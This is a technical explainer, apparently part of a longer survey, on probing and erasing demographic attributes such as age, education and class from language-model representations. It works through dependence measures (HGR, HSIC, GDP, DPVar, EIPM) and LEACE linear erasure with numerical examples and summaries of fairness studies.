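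All the probes on chatbots described so far are linear. If models encode demographic attributes in more complicated ways, linear probes will underestimate how much there is to erase. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can learn curved boundaries. They used eleven model families and eight datasets covering a broad range of identity groups.

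Overall, the linear probes did slightly better than the nonlinear ones. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.079 standard deviations. The nonlinear probes did better with some models, including the DeBERTa family and Llama-3.2-1B, and on two of the datasets, Jigsaw (online comments labelled by the groups they mention) and TwitterAAE (tweets labelled by whether they use African American English).

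Jigsaw has ten to twenty times as many training examples as two similar datasets. To check whether the nonlinear probes had only learned patterns specific to Jigsaw, Schröder and colleagues trained probes on Jigsaw and tested them on the other two datasets. The nonlinear probes still did better than the linear ones. This suggests that some information is encoded nonlinearly but takes a lot of data to find. If a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one on a small dataset, it may have had too few examples.

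The two kinds of probe can perform equally and still both perform poorly. The researchers scored probes by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores about the group's share of the texts. Linear probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on biographies labelled by the pronouns in them, but only 0.08 to 0.31 on SBIC, where the label is the group that a hateful post targets. Much of the evidence that gender is easy to read comes from texts with obvious markers such as "she", and class has no equivalent markers.

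The study reports no separate results for class, education or age, and most of its labels describe the people in a text rather than its author. TwitterAAE is the closest to inferring a writer's class, because dialect is part of how someone writes. The nonlinear probes had their largest advantage on that dataset, although training failed for many of the models.

Removing the information that linear probes use may not fully erase an attribute, even when linear and nonlinear probes are equally accurate, as in the earlier example of the four clusters. The two kinds of probe can reach the same accuracy using partly different information, so researchers have to test for remaining traces of the attribute after erasure.

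### Lines, curves and separate points

The shape of a model's representations of an ordered attribute affects how much of the attribute a given method removes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes this shape for attributes that vary along an interval, such as age. If the representation changes continuously with the attribute and no two values share the same vector, the representations form a curve, which may be straight or bend through many dimensions. Researchers call such shapes *manifolds*.

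Suppose a model places people aged 25, 45 and 65 at the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with equal numbers at each age. The first coordinate rises with age. The second has zero covariance with age but still identifies the 45-year-olds. An eraser that removes only the straight-line relationship with age in years would delete the first coordinate and leave the second. If it received three age groups instead, it would remove both, because the groups have different averages on both coordinates. Grouping ages loses detail, but it can help an eraser remove a curved relationship with age.

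The 0.97 accuracy of Chen and colleagues' probes doesn't show whether a chatbot represents SES along a line or a curve. If lower, middle and upper SES lay in order along a straight line, the probe for the middle group would fail on its own, since no single cut separates the middle from both ends. But the three probes together could still classify users correctly, because users would be assigned to the middle group whenever the other two probes gave low probabilities.

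Two 2026 studies looked at age directly, both in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 99 sentences of the form "They are 30 years old", changing only the age. They plotted the resulting vectors along the few directions of greatest variation and found a smooth arrangement, with similar ages near one another. They list its shape as a "line", which may mean that it has two ends rather than that it is straight.

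Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used arithmetic problems instead. A typical problem gave Alice's age, stated how many years older Bob was, and asked for Bob's age. They averaged the vectors for each answer from 10 to 100 and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the probabilities the model gave each possible answer. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.999, but straight-line distances between the vectors correlated with distances along the probability curve at only 0.36.

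The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the order of the ages and both curves pass through every average in that order. Even with randomly placed points, distances along any two such paths would correlate strongly if the steps were of similar length. The low figure is more informative. The two ways of measuring distance would agree on a straight line, so the ages must lie on a strongly bent curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that moving a representation along the curve shifted the model's answers smoothly through neighbouring ages, which is better evidence that the model uses this order.

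Language models also represent some other quantities as curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Although the count is a single number, it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among the average vectors for 150 different counts. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar winding curve for points in time, in almost perfect chronological order. Removing one direction from such a curve would leave much of it intact.

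*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces these shapes to patterns in how words occur together. Kozlowski and colleagues recovered affluence from the same kind of information. People probably write about 40-year-olds and 41-year-olds in much the same way, and about 80-year-olds rather differently.

Some ordered quantities have straighter representations. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters represented sizes and digits in the right order along roughly straight lines. Each had its own direction, and they shared no general direction for "more". If this holds for education and age, erasing one need not damage the other merely because both are ordered, though their representations may still overlap because the two are related in the training text.

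Education is often divided into a few named levels, so a curve drawn through "high school" and "undergraduate degree" may pass through points that don't correspond to anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this for the days of the week, which earlier studies had placed on a circle, and found that seven separate states described the representations better than a continuous ring. Education levels might also be represented as separate states, while age in years seems more likely to have meaningful intermediate values.

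None of these experiments examined how a model represents a user's age. Their prompts stated an age outright or made it the answer to a sum, and the curve for the sums may belong to two-digit numbers in general. A chatbot that infers a user's age has to combine hints from many parts of a conversation. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compared four ordered quantities in three models, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could read the value from the current piece of text. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the value from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Inferring age, education or class requires this kind of processing, so an eraser that assumes a one-dimensional curve may miss part of the representation.

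## Measuring dependence on an attribute with many or continuous values

A probe's accuracy measures how well it can guess an attribute, but for age or education, that accuracy also depends on how researchers divided the attribute into groups. Machine learning fairness researchers have looked for measures that don't need groups. They usually apply these measures to a model's predictions, such as a forecast of someone's income, though some also work for representations.

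The standard test for a two-valued attribute is *demographic parity*, in which an auditor averages the predictions within each group and compares the two averages. This doesn't work for a continuous attribute because, as Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) point out in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, a dataset contains at most one person at each exact value, so there are no groups to average over.

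### Four measures applied to one example

Take the earlier population with equal numbers of people aged 25, 45 and 65, in which everyone earns $45,000 at 45 and $25,000 at the other two ages. Code the ages as A = −1, 0 and 1, and the lower and higher incomes as Y = 0 and 1. Then

Y = 1 − A²

so age determines income exactly. Y could equally be a model's prediction of income.

*Pearson correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

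ρ(A, Y) = cov(A, Y) / (σ_A · σ_Y), where cov(A, Y) = E[AY] − E[A] · E[Y]

E stands for an average over the population and σ for a standard deviation. Each person here has A = 0 or Y = 0, so E[AY] = 0. The average of A is also 0, so the correlation is 0.

*HGR maximal correlation* takes its name from Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed it between 1935 and 1959. It is the highest Pearson correlation that anyone could obtain by first transforming both variables:

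HGR(A, Y) = max over f and g of ρ(f(A), g(Y))

The functions f and g can take any shape, as long as their values vary. In the example, f(A) = 1 − A² and g(Y) = Y have a correlation of 1, so HGR is 1. HGR is 0 only if the two variables are independent. It is 1 if some function of one always equals some function of the other. This can happen even when one variable doesn't determine the other, as when someone with an income of $25,000 could be 25 or 65. When two variables jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, HGR is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022, *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*).

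*HSIC*, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares pairs of people. It needs two *kernels*, functions that express how similar two ages are (k) and how similar two incomes are (l). For n people,

HSIC = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k̃(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) · l̃(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)

The tildes mean that each table of similarities has been shifted so that every row and column averages zero. The result depends heavily on the kernels. A linear kernel multiplies the two values together, which reduces HSIC to the squared covariance, so it is 0 in the example. A kernel that equals 1 for identical values and 0 for different ones gives 4/27. Continuous attributes usually get a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − a′)²/2γ²). With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is 0 only if the two variables are independent.

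A figure like 4/27 is hard to interpret because it changes with the kernel and its width γ. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a normalised version that is less sensitive to these choices.

*Generalized demographic parity* (GDP) is the average gap between the mean prediction at each value of the attribute and the overall mean. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, introduced it, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues later used it to evaluate an erasure method. The formula is

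ΔGDP = E_A | E[Y | A] − E[Y] |

The overall mean in the example is 1/3. The means for the three ages differ from it by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the average gap is 4/9. Unlike the other measures, the average gap converts directly into money. The two incomes differ by $20,000, and 4/9 of that is about $8,900.

GDP also has a weakness, because it compares only average predictions. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every 45-year-old, while at each of the other two ages it predicts 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. The average is 0.5 at every age, so GDP is 0, even though a prediction of 0.5 shows that someone is 45. The table compares this second case with the first.

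| Measure | Income peaks at 45 | Equal averages, different spread | Does zero guarantee independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 | No |
| HGR | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| HSIC, linear kernels | 0 | 0 | No |
| HSIC, identical-or-not kernels | 4/27 | 1/9 | Yes, for categories |
| GDP | 4/9 | 0 | Only for yes-or-no predictions |

Comparing group averages is enough for yes-or-no predictions, because the share of people who get a "yes" fixes the whole distribution. For scores and probabilities, comparing averages can miss differences even between only two groups. *Retiring ∆DP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard demographic parity gap does not measure violations precisely, and proposes comparing whole distributions instead.

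### What age groups hide

The simplest way to handle age is to divide people into young and old and compare the averages. In the example, the result depends entirely on where the line is drawn. In the 45 row, half of the 45-year-olds are assumed to fall on each side.

| Dividing age | Average income, younger group | Average income, older group | GDP | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | $25,000 | $35,000 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
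| 45 | $31,667 | $31,667 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | $35,000 | $25,000 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| None (three separate ages) | – | – | 4/9 | 1 |

Young people appear to be worse off if age is cut at 35, and old people do if it is cut at 55. With a cut at 45, income is completely independent of the age group, so no measure can recover the pattern from the grouped data. Even HGR, which can detect any dependence, is 0.

Using more groups reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues' 18–64 group, for example, would still hide the $20,000 difference between 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds. In a whole population, merging groups can lower GDP and HGR but never raise them.

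In a sample, very fine groups cause the opposite error, because the average of a small group varies by chance. Suppose 1,000 people have predicted incomes that are unrelated to age, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Chance alone would produce a GDP of about $1,000 with five equal age groups and about $3,500 with 50.

Another approach is to derive the groups from the data. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, developed an algorithm that looks for the grouping that best reflects a model's unfairness, taking group sizes into account. They tested it on skin tone in two collections of face photographs and report that it captured disparities that predefined groups missed. However, searching for the most unequal grouping tends to turn up some inequality by chance, so it is safer to choose the groups on one set of people and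 measure the gap on another.

### Estimating the measures from a sample

*Kernel smoothing* avoids fixed groups. To estimate the average prediction at age 45, an auditor takes a weighted average over everyone, with the largest weights on people closest to 45:

m(a) = Σᵢ K((Aᵢ − a)/h) · Yᵢ / Σᵢ K((Aᵢ − a)/h)

The function K falls as the age difference grows, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly. Jiang and colleagues proved that the estimate of GDP approaches the true value faster with this soft grouping than with fixed groups. Choosing the bandwidth involves a similar compromise, because one that is too wide flattens the peak at 45 and one that is too narrow makes the estimate follow random variation.

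Smoothing also becomes impractical when the attribute consists of many scores. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) considers a profile of ten demographic percentages. The published GDP program uses 18 grid points per dimension, so it would need 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, points for this profile. Storing their coordinates for a batch of 200 examples would take about 28.6 petabytes. Smoothing is still manageable for a measure of class with two or three scores.

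HSIC handles several scores more easily because it uses only the similarity between each pair of people. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and the largest dataset in the same study had 66,666 training examples, or about 4.4 billion pairs. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore used linear kernels, which avoid the full table of pairs but can miss curved relationships like the one between age and income in the example.

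HGR is the hardest to estimate. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) explains that the formula fails when applied directly to a sample. If everyone in the sample has a different exact age, f can assign to each age the income of the one person of that age. The correlation is then 1, even if age and income are unrelated in the population. Every practical method therefore has to restrict f and g, and the estimate depends on the restriction.

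For attributes with a few categories, HGR has an exact solution, which Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe. It starts from a table in which each entry is the share of people with a given combination of values, divided by the square root of the product of the two overall shares. For the income example, the table is:

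| | Age 25 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $45,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Singular value decomposition splits any such table into independent patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The largest singular value is always 1, so it carries no information about dependence. The second largest is HGR. Here the two rows are at right angles and each has length 1, so both singular values are 1, and HGR is 1 as before.

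Attributes with more values can have more patterns of dependence. With education, for example, one pattern might separate graduates from everyone else and another the middle levels from both ends. Lee and colleagues penalise several patterns together because penalising only the strongest can leave others in place until the strongest reaches zero.

### HGR as a training penalty

A measure of dependence can also help to train a model. The model then minimises its prediction error plus a penalty:

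total loss = prediction error + λ · HGR(prediction, attribute)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for lower dependence. Training requires calculating how each small change to the model would affect the penalty, which rules out many older ways of estimating HGR.

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, solved this problem by penalising an upper bound on HGR. They wanted to protect attributes such as financial status without the abrupt thresholds that grouping creates. As Lee and colleagues explain, the bound is a chi-squared divergence calculated on a grid. It equals the sum of the squared singular values after the first. The bound can be far above HGR. If predictions exactly reproduced an education variable with six levels, HGR would be 1 but the divergence would be 5.

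*Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) replaced f and g with two neural networks trained to make their outputs as correlated as possible, while the predictive model is trained to predict accurately and keep that correlation low. Training alternates among the three. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) moved the penalty from the final prediction to the representation, which can have many dimensions. It also proved that the networks' estimate converges to the true HGR with suitable networks and enough data, though the proof gives little indication of how accurate the estimate is for a particular sample.

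Many earlier methods used a single adversary, an opposing network trained to predict the attribute. The income example shows how this can fail. If someone earns $45,000, the best prediction of their age is 45. If they earn $25,000, they are equally likely to be 25 or 65, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is again 45. The adversary therefore does no better than always guessing 45, and neither would any probe trained to predict age in years by minimizing squared error, however complex. HGR avoids this failure because it also transforms the age, for example by squaring it. A classifier that predicts which of the three ages someone is would avoid it too.

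Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, in which one of two input features followed a sine curve in the sensitive attribute for half of the target classes. Without a penalty, the HGR between representation and attribute was 0.52 and the model was 79% accurate. With the penalty at λ = 13, HGR fell to 0.05 and accuracy to 68%. The network that transformed the attribute had learned the sine curve without the penalty, but could no longer find it once the penalty was applied.

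They then compared the three HGR methods with others on five real datasets, tuning the penalties to give the models similar accuracy. The table shows results for two of the datasets. The last column shows the average gap between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean, with people divided into 50 equal groups by the attribute. This amounts to GDP with groups.

| Data | Method | Squared error | HGR, neural estimate | HGR, kernel estimate | Gap across 50 groups |
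|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | No penalty | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.059 |
| US census | Mary and colleagues | 0.541 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| US census | Grari, Ruf and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| US census | Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| Crime | No penalty | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.353 |
| Crime | Mary and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.115 | 0.064 |
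| Crime | Grari, Ruf and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| Crime | Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues | 0.783 | 0.369 | 0.087 | 0.043 |

All three methods greatly reduced dependence and roughly doubled the error. The differences among them are mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the results don't establish which is best. More strikingly, the neural HGR estimate for the penalised models on the crime data is three to four times the kernel estimate, although both are supposed to measure the same quantity on the same predictions. Whether a model met a requirement to keep HGR below 0.2 would therefore depend on the estimator.

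Lower dependence isn't always desirable. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki give the example of car insurance in a market where young drivers make more claims. If the average premium were the same at every age, older drivers would generally pay more than their real cost and young drivers less. They describe an alternative, *equalized odds*, which requires premiums to be independent of age only among people with the same actual claim costs.

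### Criticism and alternatives since 2025

HGR is still in use. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes an HGR penalty in its comparisons, though only for gender, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) uses HGR to measure improvements in fairness. The second paper also argues that using HGR to reduce the dependence between the attribute and the data before anyone has chosen a prediction task may remove more information than a fair prediction requires.

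The more basic criticism concerns how accurately HGR can be estimated. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates were not accurate enough to rank models by their bias. Giuliani and Lombardi tested this on artificial data for which they knew the best transformations. The kernel method of Mary and colleagues often underestimated the true correlation. The neural method overestimated it for points scattered around a circle, and its transformations worked poorly on new points from the same distribution. Its results also varied noticeably between random seeds.

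Giuliani and Lombardi keep HGR but restrict f and g to polynomials, such as a combination of age, age squared and age cubed. The calculation gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 2 is enough for the income example. On three real datasets, including one on age and income, degrees above about 3 added little. However, low-degree polynomials miss more complicated patterns, such as one rapidly oscillating curve in the paper's tests.

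They also trained models with a penalty that applied only when HGR exceeded a chosen limit. In the Adult dataset, keeping HGR with age below 0.2 lowered the score for ranking people by income only from 0.91 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In census data, keeping HGR with income below 0.4 lowered the share of variation in child poverty that the model explained from 69% to 20%. Both limits also held on data outside the training set. For crime rates and the share of white residents, a limit of 0.3 held in training, but HGR was 0.37 on new data.

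Petrulionyte and colleagues question whether full independence should be the goal at all. In job recommendations, for instance, they would want average salaries to be similar across demographic profiles, but would let the recommendations differ in other ways because people differ in their need for flexible hours or remote work. They propose penalising *DPVar*, the variance of the mean prediction across values of the attribute:

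DPVar = Var_A(E[Y | A])

This measure is 2/9 in the income example and, like GDP, is zero exactly when the averages are equal. A second neural network learns to predict the model's output from the attribute, which avoids a grid. Training accounts for how this second network would change as the model changes.

In a test on artificial data, the attribute had a nonlinear effect on the average of one feature and affected only the spread of another. The best model under the new method's criterion should give less weight to the first feature and keep the second, and one version of the method did almost exactly that. Penalties based on linear relationships, including linear HSIC, could not detect the effect on the average. On real data about crime in 1,994 American communities, with the ten-part demographic profile, linear HSIC did about as well as the new method over most of the range. The comparison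 did not include an HGR penalty.

Equal averages are a reasonable goal for a final prediction, but they are not enough for a representation, as in the earlier example of the four clusters. Kong and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. Their measure, EIPM, is the average distance between the distribution of representations at each value of the attribute and the overall distribution:

EIPM = E_A [ distance(P(Z | A), P(Z)) ]

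Here Z is the representation and P is its distribution. The distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen family. If the family is rich enough and EIPM is 0, then GDP is also 0 for every prediction computed from Z.

Kong and colleagues estimate EIPM by smoothing over the attribute, for example by giving more weight to people of similar age, but not over the representation. The estimate's convergence rate therefore doesn't depend on the representation's dimension, which matters for language models because their representations have thousands of dimensions. The theory covers a single continuous attribute, such as age or income, so it would need to be extended for a class measure with several scores.

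## Linear erasure with more than two values

Linear erasure aims for linear guardedness, which requires representations to have the same average at every value of the attribute. This is a weaker requirement than making whole distributions equal, but a single formula meets it for an existing model without retraining.

### From repeated projection to equal averages

Earlier methods worked towards linear guardedness by trial and error. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, deletes the directions the probe used, and trains a new probe on what is left. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information.

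For a two-valued attribute, each round of INLP deletes one dimension. With *k* values, the probe has *k* sets of weights, so each round can delete up to *k* dimensions. *LEACE* reports a test on 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the older language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and probes still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The LEACE method needed to delete only 17. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. Erasing them affected BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from parts of speech.

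For two-valued gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting one direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single deletion also changed the rest of the representation less.

The central theorem of *LEACE* shows that, under a convex loss, a linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the groups' average representations differ. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation. Convexity means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions, so giving everyone in a group the group's average prediction can't make the probe worse. If all groups have the same average representation, everyone then gets the same prediction, which is a constant guess. Conversely,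 if one group's average differs from the rest, a probe can beat a constant guess by slightly raising its score for that group in the direction of the difference.

With one-hot coding, this condition is the same as zero covariance. If *Xᵢ* is one number in the representation and *Zⱼ* is 1 for people at level *j* and 0 for everyone else, then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Every level has some people in it, so the covariance is zero exactly when the average at level *j* equals the overall average.

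### The formula

LEACE edits a representation *x* as follows:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

1. Subtract the overall average, then multiply by W. This step, called *whitening*, stretches and rotates the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Multiply by P, which keeps only the part that lies in directions where the levels' averages differ.
3. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from *x*.

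Of all linear edits that achieve guardedness, this one changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance.

An equivalent procedure predicts the labels from *x* by linear regression, then subtracts the part of *x* that is linearly related to that prediction. Developers therefore need labels to fit the eraser but not to use it, so they can apply it to the representation of a user whose education they don't know. Any coordinate that has zero covariance with all the labels does not change.

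Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose one coordinate holds the length of a user's message, and another holds length plus education, coded as −1 or 1 and unrelated to length. Deleting the second coordinate would remove education but also one of the two copies of length. LEACE estimates education from the difference between the coordinates and subtracts it from the second, so both still hold length and later layers can still read it from either one.

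For an attribute with *k* levels, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. The differences between each level's average representation and the overall average add up to zero when weighted by the levels' shares of the population, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. Three education levels take up two dimensions, or only one if their averages lie on a straight line.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure of attributes such as smiling from four image models' 768-dimensional representations of celebrity photographs. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, but between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs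 of other people. The squared error in the averages grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so a chatbot with 5,120 dimensions would need nearly seven times as many examples as these image models for the same error.

### Coding the levels

LEACE also accepts numerical labels, such as years of schooling, but then it guarantees less. Suppose low, middle and high education are equally common, and their average representations are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Anyone who codes the levels as 0, 1 and 2 gets these covariances:

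- first coordinate: (0·0 + 1·1 + 2·2)/3 − 1 · 1 = 2/3
- second coordinate: (0·0 + 1·1 + 2·0)/3 − 1 · 1/3 = 0

LEACE therefore changes only the first coordinate. With one-hot coding, it removes two independent directions. The table shows the averages under each coding, assuming that people's deviations from their level's average are uncorrelated between the coordinates.

| Education | Before erasure | After erasing the score 0, 1, 2 | After erasing one-hot labels |
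|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1/3) |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| High | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1/3) |

Erasing the numerical score leaves the middle value identifiable from the second coordinate, as in the earlier example of three ages on a curve. A linear probe can still separate the middle value from the other two, although no linear regression can predict the score. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because *LEACE* restricts its guarantee for numerical labels to linear regressions scored by squared error.

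The numerical result also depends on the spacing of the scores. Coding the same levels as 10, 12 and 16 years of schooling would give covariances of 2 and −2/9, and LEACE would remove a slightly different direction. One-hot coding avoids this choice, because once the averages are equal at every level, the representation has zero covariance with any numbers assigned to the levels. One-hot coding discards the order of the levels, but this does not affect linear erasure. Indicators that keep the order, such as "at least middle" and "high", produce the same eraser, because each set of indicators can be calculated from the other.

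Age is harder because it has many values. One-hot coding of every year from 18 to 90 would remove up to 72 dimensions and need a reliable average for each year. Coding age as a single number removes only one dimension, which is too few if ages lie along a strongly bent curve, as they did in the experiments with arithmetic problems. A compromise is to give LEACE several functions of age, such as age, age squared and age cubed. This removes at most three dimensions and eliminates any relationship between age and the average representation that a cubic curve can describe. Sharper changes, such as a jump at retirement, would partly remain.

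### Erasing attributes separately or together

A developer who wants to remove both education and income could apply LEACE to one and then the other. The second edit doesn't undo the first, because both are linear. But information about the combination of education and income can remain after both edits.

Suppose education and income each have three levels, and one coordinate of the representation is +1 when a person's two levels agree and −1 when they differ:

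| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle education | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| High education | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If education and income levels match for 60% of people at every education level and at every income level, the coordinate averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in all six groups. It therefore has zero covariance with both sets of labels, and neither edit changes it. It can still be used to identify exactly who has mismatched levels, which sociologists call status inconsistency. Anyone who also knows a person's education can work out their income level when the coordinate is +1 and rule out one income level when it is −1. In real data, the share of people with matching levels would probably vary by level, so erasure would change the coordinate somewhat.

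Fairness researchers call a similar pattern in a model's decisions *fairness gerrymandering*. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates it with a scoring system that shows no difference by gender alone or by skin tone alone, but gives fewer positive predictions to lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women than to other groups.

Nonlinear methods have the same problem if they treat the attributes separately. A representation can be fully independent of one attribute overall but still depend on it among people who share a value of another, as with the business travellers and holidaymakers in the earlier example. He et al. prove that LEACE can leave an attribute linearly readable within such groups, even if the two attributes are unrelated. In their test on the image model CLIP, a linear probe given the second attribute scored 0.579 after LEACE.

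*LEACE* reports an experiment that erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Among people in the same profession, the classifier recognised that profession more often for one gender than for the other. Erasure reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose again to 0.158 after the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

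Treating each combination of attribute values, or *cell*, as one value of a single attribute solves the agree-or-differ problem. The average at any education level is a weighted average of its cells' averages, so if all cells have the same average, all education levels do too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the same point about predictions, that fairness across all combinations guarantees fairness for each attribute and every subset of attributes.

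With three education levels, three income levels and four age groups, the options are:

| What LEACE equalises | Calculation | Most dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for each attribute separately | 2 + 2 + 3 | 7 |
| Averages for every pair of attributes | 7 + (2·2) + (2·3) + (2·3) | 23 |
| Averages for all 36 cells | 3·3·4 − 1 | 35 |

Even 35 dimensions are less than 1% of a 5,120-dimensional representation. Finding enough people for each cell is the bigger difficulty. A sample of 3,600 users would give 100 per cell on average, but because the attributes are correlated, some cells would have far fewer, such as older people with little schooling and high incomes. The number of cells also multiplies with each new attribute. Equalising pairs is a reasonable compromise when some of the 36 cells are nearly empty, though a pattern involving all three attributes could remain.

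Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, compared separate and joint erasure on 23,000 training tweets, with the author's gender, age, location and race each coded as two values. They extended INLP to 80 overlapping groups, from broad ones such as women to narrow ones such as older white women in the United States. Each round deleted 80 dimensions, and performance at detecting hate speech fell drastically after four rounds. Much of that loss was avoidable, because the four attributes have only 16 combinations of values and each of the 80 groups is a union of those combinations. LEACE would therefore remove at most 15 dimensions in total.

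As a remedy, the researchers deleted only the strongest direction in each round. They measured how far the share of hateful tweets detected in each group differed from the overall share. The average difference was 0.102 without erasure. Among versions that lost at most about 10% of performance, it was 0.076 after separate erasure, 0.064 with the 16 cells and 0.054 with all 80 groups. When they allowed a loss of only 5%, the differences were 0.079, 0.083 and 0.086, respectively, which reversed the order. On biographies of nurses and surgeons, the three versions were almost equal.

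The benefit of treating attributes jointly varies among other methods. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained image representations to be independent of sex and youth, then used them to predict whether people had been rated attractive. The gap in error rates among the four combined groups was 22.9 percentage points when training treated the attributes separately and 12.8 when it treated them jointly. But *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports that its nonlinear method prevented leakage about combined groups even when it handled each attribute separately.

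Linear erasure doesn't reliably reduce gaps in a model's outputs between combined groups either. In *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), LEACE cut the largest boundary-error gap between combined groups from 30.7 to 6.0 in an image segmentation task, but on hospital records the gap between combined groups grew from 46.6 to 54.4. The hospital comparison also replaced the model's own final classifier with a linear one, which may account for some of the increase.

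### Errors in the labels

People misreport their education and annotators misjudge it, but random mistakes do surprisingly little harm to linear erasure. Suppose the chance of each mistake depends only on a person's true level, not on anything else in their text. A *confusion matrix* C lists these chances, with the entry in row *i* and column *j* giving the probability that someone at level *i* receives label *j*. It follows from the definition of covariance that

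Cov(X, recorded label) = Cov(X, true label) · C

If C is invertible, meaning that we could calculate the true shares of each level from the recorded ones, both covariances span the same directions. LEACE removes exactly those directions, so with unlimited data the recorded labels would produce the same eraser as the true ones.

For example, suppose 80% of people in the earlier three-level example get the right label and 10% get each of the wrong ones. The recorded groups then have averages of (0.3, 0.1), (1, 0.8) and (1.7, 0.1). The differences between these averages are 70% as large as the true differences and point in the same directions. Estimating the smaller differences equally well would take about twice as many people. Random error in a numerical income figure likewise leaves its covariance with the representation unchanged.

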